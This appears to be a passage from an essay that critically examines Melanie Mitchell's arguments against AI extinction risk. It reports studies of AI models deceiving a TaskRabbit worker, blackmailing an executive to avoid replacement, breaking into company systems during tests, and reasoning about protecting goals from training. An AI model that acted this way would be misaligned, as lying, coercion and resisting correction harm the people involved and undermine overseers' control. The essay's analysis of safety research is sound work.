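The "expert systems" of the 1980s are a precedent for this. Mitchell and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss them in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. Engineers interviewed doctors and other professionals, turned their answers into rules, and expected the resulting systems to replace the professionals. They failed because the experts couldn't put much of what they knew into words. For the same reason, Mitchell warns against reading too much into a model that passes the bar exam, since a person who passed it could do many other things that the model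 can't. Epoch's results fit that warning.

It is less clear that a lack of knowledge makes a machine safe. A person who has never held a baby can still break into a computer network, and GPT-6 Astra can do mathematics without having had a childhood. A system that is very good at its task but ignorant of what people take for granted may do more damage than one that understands what it is doing.

### The worker and the CAPTCHA

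Mitchell also argues that people easily see a mind behind fluent language. They did so in the 1960s with ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, and phrases like "I think" and "I want" in modern chatbots' output encourage it. This tendency is the background to her claim that current systems "have no desires" and are just tools.

Her example was a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. Mitchell looked into the story for her newsletter in June 2023 and told Griffiths "that's not at all what happened". GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or access the web. A human tester was typing everything in, and the tester suggested using TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

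The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to look for dangerous abilities, ran the test. In OpenAI's account, published with GPT-4 in March 2023, the worker asks, half joking, whether the customer is a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 writes that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It then tells the worker that it has a vision impairment.

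Mitchell was right that the newspaper version left out most of the human involvement. People supplied the goal and the idea of hiring somebody, and they carried out the actions. But "not at all" goes too far, because the lie came from GPT-4, and the lie is the part that matters most for safety. Developers can easily connect a model to a web browser, and they have since done so many times.

### Wanting something and acting as if you do

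You can predict a chess program's moves quite well by assuming that it is trying to beat you, even though it doesn't want to win and feels nothing when it loses. It will take an undefended queen, and if you block one attack, it will find another.

Bengio's argument about survival as an instrumental subgoal requires only this second kind of wanting, so it doesn't depend on whether the system feels anything. Even if Mitchell is right that language models have no desires, that would not refute the argument.

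Mitchell's better reply is that the goals come from people. That was true in the CAPTCHA case and again in 2026, when Claude models broke into real companies' systems while pursuing a task that testers had set. But a goal set by a person can still lead to harm that the person never asked for, which is what worried Bengio.

Mitchell has also become less certain about what goes on inside the models. At Princeton she asked when a machine crosses the line into actually understanding or thinking, and answered, "I don't know."

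### Blackmail as role play

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, a model managing the company's email learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another system. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent, though nobody had suggested blackmail. But Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use.

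In her 2025 *Science* column *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, Mitchell explains behaviour like this as role play. An AI that discovers a guilty secret hours before its own shutdown sounds like the start of a thriller, and the models, which were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, continue the story.

This is plausible, but one result fits it awkwardly. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it was playing along with a story, it did so much less when it had spotted the story. (What a model writes about its situation is not a reliable guide to why it acts, so this doesn't settle the question.)

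Calling the behaviour role play also doesn't make it harmless, because a model that plays a blackmailer and has access to a real email account sends real threats. But Mitchell's explanation does give a reason to doubt that the behaviour would last. An actor stops being Macbeth when the play is over, while taking over the world would presumably require pursuing a goal for a long time and in many situations.

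In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it attributed to its developers. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

This happened only occasionally, and the model attributed the goals to its developers, so it is still far from a machine with a lasting plan of its own. Mitchell could again call it role play, since people have written a great deal about AIs that protect their goals from training. But if role play changes the outcome of a model's training, the next model will inherit the change, even if the first model never wanted anything.

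## Mitchell on the evidence for extinction scenarios and the cost of dwelling on them

At the debate, Mitchell considered three ways AI might end humanity: an AI turns malevolent by itself, an AI destroys us by misreading a request, or people use AI to destroy everyone. She rejected all three and argued that dwelling on them without evidence is itself harmful.

Mitchell thought a malevolent machine was unrealistic for the foreseeable future, and her opponents didn't really claim otherwise. Bengio's argument was about instrumental subgoals, which require no ill will. Mitchell addressed that argument two years later in an interview published as *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI* (Nordell, 2025). She said AI researchers equate intelligence with the single-minded pursuit of a goal and assume that a machine could be superintelligent while standing outside society. She called this "a house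 of cards of assumptions" and cited the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's view that people who describe the risks of AI are really describing the risks of capitalism.

Chiang's comparison isn't very reassuring. Companies are deeply embedded in society, and the people who run them have common sense, yet some companies still do great damage in pursuit of profit.

### The machine that misreads a request

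The computer scientist Stuart Russell supplied the best-known example of a misread request. He asked what would happen if people told a superintelligent climate control system to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels, and it decided to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell calls this kind of story a fallacy. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence is better than people at practically everything, including common sense.
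2. Anything with common sense knows that people who want a stable climate also want to be alive to enjoy it.
3. A machine that knows this won't kill people to carry out the request.
4. So a machine that did kill them would not be a superintelligence.
5. It would make no sense to give unchecked power to a machine that lacked common sense.

Mitchell made an earlier version of the argument in a 2019 *New York Times* essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She wrote that emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the rest of human intelligence. She argued that a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals, values and social judgment by living in human society, but admitted that she couldn't prove this.

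In February 2021 Mitchell debated Russell on the Munk Debates podcast. The motion was that the pursuit of true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time," according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Mitchell said it would be a mistake to call a machine superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task. Russell replied that a powerful system could have goals that are good or bad for people, and that it is very hard to write down everything we mean by "good".

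*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a forum post about the podcast, suggests that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligence". Russell meant the power to steer the future towards any of a wide range of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful. If so, her conclusion is true by definition but doesn't make anybody safer, because a machine that can outplan every government on Earth is dangerous whether or not it counts as intelligent.

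### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Byrnes disputed the inference that an AI with common sense wouldn't kill people. He wrote that common sense includes knowledge of what is true, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and of what people ought to do, such as not murdering a friend to take his stuff. High-functioning sociopaths are good at the first kind and know about the second, but the second doesn't motivate them. Byrnes expects an AI to be the same unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

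Mitchell had already heard this objection from the podcast host Jeremie Harris. In Harris (2021), *Existential risk from AI*, she replied that sociopaths do have emotions and did grow up among other people, and that "there's just some kind of deficit there". But she conceded most of what Byrnes needs by agreeing that sociopaths can be fairly intelligent, function very well in society and cause great damage.

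Her own example of a helpful machine shows the same gap between guessing what somebody wants and doing it. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When she mistyped something, it tried to work out what she had meant, and it was right surprisingly often. But its programmers had to build it both to guess her meaning and to act on the guess.

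To defeat Byrnes's reply, Mitchell would have to show both that a machine can't become very capable without growing up among people, much as a child does, and that such an upbringing reliably makes it care about them. She told Harris she would bet that human-level intelligence requires such an upbringing. Language models' current abilities in mathematics and programming count against a broader version of that claim. On the second point, Harris pointed out that Hitler had parents too. Asked whether a badly raised superintelligence could be an existential risk, Mitchell said "it's possible" but very distant.

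Three years later she sounded more confident. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which she said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". Her argument depends on this claim, but she states it only as a belief.

Her more recent work makes the argument harder to sustain. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she described AI systems that beat people at advanced mathematics but fail at problems for schoolchildren. In one of her examples, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The small ones still count, so the total is 190. Researchers at Apple found that models did much worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

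If abilities are this uneven, a machine could be far better than any person at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers, and still have patchy common sense. Mitchell can reply that such a machine isn't a superintelligence, but her argument then depends on people refusing to give it power, and she doesn't expect them to refuse. She told Harris that giving autonomy to machines "that are not intelligent at all" was much more of a threat than superintelligence.

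Harris also suggested a subtler failure, in which the machine understands the request but its clever solution has an effect nobody foresaw. Mitchell called this a good counterargument and compared it to Bitcoin, whose brilliant inventors wanted to decentralise money and may not have foreseen how much mining would damage the environment.

### People who want to destroy humanity

Mitchell told Griffiths that a bad actor was the only plausible route to extinction, but she doubted that AI would give such a person an incredibly powerful new way to cause it. On stage she added that terrorists can already find instructions for weapons online. To kill everyone, she argued, an attack would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology, which would take a series of improbable events.

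Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five layers of defense and each independently stops nine attacks out of ten. One attack in 100,000 gets through. If AI helps the attacker at every stage, so that each layer stops only half the attacks, one in 32 gets through. The protection multiplies only if the layers fail independently, and an attacker with a capable AI could use it against all of them. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Even at 1 in 100,000, a thousand attempts would carry about a 1 percent chance that at least one gets through.

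AI has already helped with one stage. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed an AI system for designing medicines. It produced thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. But an attacker would still have to manufacture the chemical, which is difficult, and expose eight billion people to it, which is far harder. Mitchell's argument is strongest here, because killing everybody is much harder than killing millions.

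It is less clear that the layers will keep up. In 2021 Harris asked Mitchell whether society would adapt in time to the changes from AI. "No. I mean, it's already shown that we can't," she said, citing disinformation on social media. She also couldn't imagine laws keeping pace with the technology. But in the June 2023 interview for The Hub, she was "very optimistic" about governments' attempts to regulate AI. She isn't contradicting herself, since a society can cope badly with disinformation and still survive, but regulation is one of the layers she was counting on.

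Some other sceptics think we would be safe even from a superintelligence. They argue that it would need people to run its power stations and make its chips, so it would want to preserve us, much as we want to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the best chances to intervene come before anybody builds such a system, because afterwards it could find its own resources and persuade or manipulate the people meant to stop it.

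### What would count as evidence

Mitchell wanted claims about extinction to rest on scientific evidence. On stage, she compared such claims to unfounded fears about vaccines, which can lead people to demand restrictions that do more harm than good.

She also pointed to the field's record of bad predictions. Her 2026 essay quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and ten years later there is a dire shortage of them.

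This is a good reason to distrust anybody who gives a confident date, as well as anybody who is confident that nothing will happen soon. Mitchell wrote in 2019 that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". In 2025 she told Nordell that nobody in the 1980s had imagined machines could learn so much just from language.

The vaccine comparison also helps the pro side. We can call fears about an approved vaccine unfounded because its developers had to test it before they could sell it. Tegmark wanted a similar rule for AI, and on stage he asked the con side for extraordinary evidence that AI is not a threat. His rule makes sense for selling a product, but it doesn't show that the resolution is true, because a regulator can refuse to approve an untested drug without believing it is poisonous.

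*Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that the worse a danger could be, the less evidence people should need before taking it seriously. The paper responds to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday. But even a low standard of evidence has to rule out some scenarios, or every frightening story would meet it.

Byrnes offered an example that does meet that standard. Suppose astronomers see an alien fleet getting closer every year. Nobody has data on earlier alien fleets or could calculate the chance that this one will wipe us out, but it would be absurd to call the risk negligible. Somebody might model the risk on cases where one species on Earth wiped out another, but Byrnes pointed out that the same model would then apply to advanced AI.

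Mitchell could answer that astronomers can see the fleet, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. Bengio addressed this on stage when he said that there is no evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but there is clear evidence that AI systems keep getting more intelligent. In other words, we can see something coming, even though we don't know how far it will get.

Researchers can't have data on human extinction before it happens, but they can test the steps that might lead to it. They can check whether a system that correctly describes what its user wants will still act against those wishes, whether it accepts being switched off when it understands what that means, and whether defences hold against attackers who use AI. Mitchell has named a test of her own, a very strict Turing test in which expert judges question a machine for hours. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the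 software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on whether a machine will pass it by 2029. She told Harris that a pass would surprise her very much and "move the needle" on whether the system had some general intelligence.

Such results may not settle much, however. When forecasters who disagreed about AI risk looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, the answer to one of the best was expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between them by only 1.2 points.

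### Half of AI researchers

In 2023 Tegmark and others were repeating the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* reports that only 738 of them, or 17 percent, responded. Just 162 answered the question about extinction through human inability to control AI, and Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people had put the chance at 10 percent or more.

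The low response rate is a bigger problem than the small number of respondents. If those 162 people were a random sample of the field, the true figure would probably lie between 42 and 58 percent. But if none of the people who didn't respond would have said 10 percent or more, the true share would be about 9 percent, and if all of them would have, it would be about 91. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the survey alone where between them the true share lies.

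The question was also vague. It covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" rather than extinction alone, and it had no time limit. Another group answered a broader question about AI causing the same outcome in any way, and their median answer was 5 percent. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

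AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The claim about "half" was therefore at the top of the range, but it wasn't just a product of a small sample of 81 people. Mitchell could also draw support from the same survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds to the full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Those two events should be close together, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of the answers were guesses.

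A larger sample doesn't fix the problem of who responds, either. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she had ignored her invitation to take part. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people who get less email, and people who are keen to be heard.

The surveys show that serious concern is common among researchers, which refutes the idea that only cranks worry about extinction, but they don't show that the researchers are right. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

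Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported on a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Mitchell had told Griffiths that it is "great marketing" to say your AI could destroy humanity, and some people read Hubinger's post that way because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But Hubinger also said that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, which counts against that reading.

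### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as disinformation and bias. This argument combines the claims that attention is limited, that talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, and that extinction is too unlikely to deserve the attention.

Attention is limited, but as Byrnes wrote, by that logic climate change is a distraction from obesity, and obesity is a distraction from something else. One of his readers fairly objected that priorities matter, and that a government shouldn't spend billions rescuing one man from Mars while it neglects cheaper ways to help. But setting priorities means comparing how large and how likely the dangers are. Mitchell can say that extinction is too unlikely to take priority, but its likelihood was the subject of the debate, so she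 can't use that as an argument against the resolution.

Researchers can test directly whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI could do. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

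The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only three of these effects are statistically clear after correction for the number of tests: both increases in the top row and the 0.18 below them. The 0.18 means that reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction.

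The drop of 0.42 is the best evidence for Mitchell, but its corrected p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the drop didn't reappear in the larger third study. The p-value in that study implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a real drop of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The paper's title overstates the result a little, but the data make a large effect on public concern hard to believe.

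The participants read a handful of headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but money a foundation spends on one can't be spent on the other, and the same is true of a parliamentary committee's time. The experiments didn't measure research funding or lawmakers' time, where a distraction would do the most damage.

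Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported. They note that California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also doubt that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the boom.

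Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark runs. That doesn't make their analysis wrong. Its political evidence is only a handful of examples, though, and nobody knows what lawmakers would have done if they had never heard about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data could help with present harms but do nothing about a superintelligence.

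Mitchell still holds that present harms deserve the attention. She told Nordell in 2025 that she was "not super worried" about existential risk, but did worry about scams, disinformation, and threats to privacy and civil rights. Her 2026 essay adds that the wrong picture of AI leads to the wrong laws. People who imagine a rogue agent will want to limit the computing power used for training and demand "compelling evidence" that AI won't deceive anyone, while those who see a new tool might regulate it like a medical device or a car.

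This is a better argument than the one about distraction, because bad laws would do damage even if the public worried about every harm in the right proportion. But the two pictures lead to fairly similar laws. Regulators also want evidence that a new medical device is safe before a company can sell it, and Tegmark was asking for much the same thing. In 2021 Mitchell had mentioned a proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", named after the American agency that approves drugs. She worried that it would take many breakthroughs before anyone could certify an algorithm as safe.
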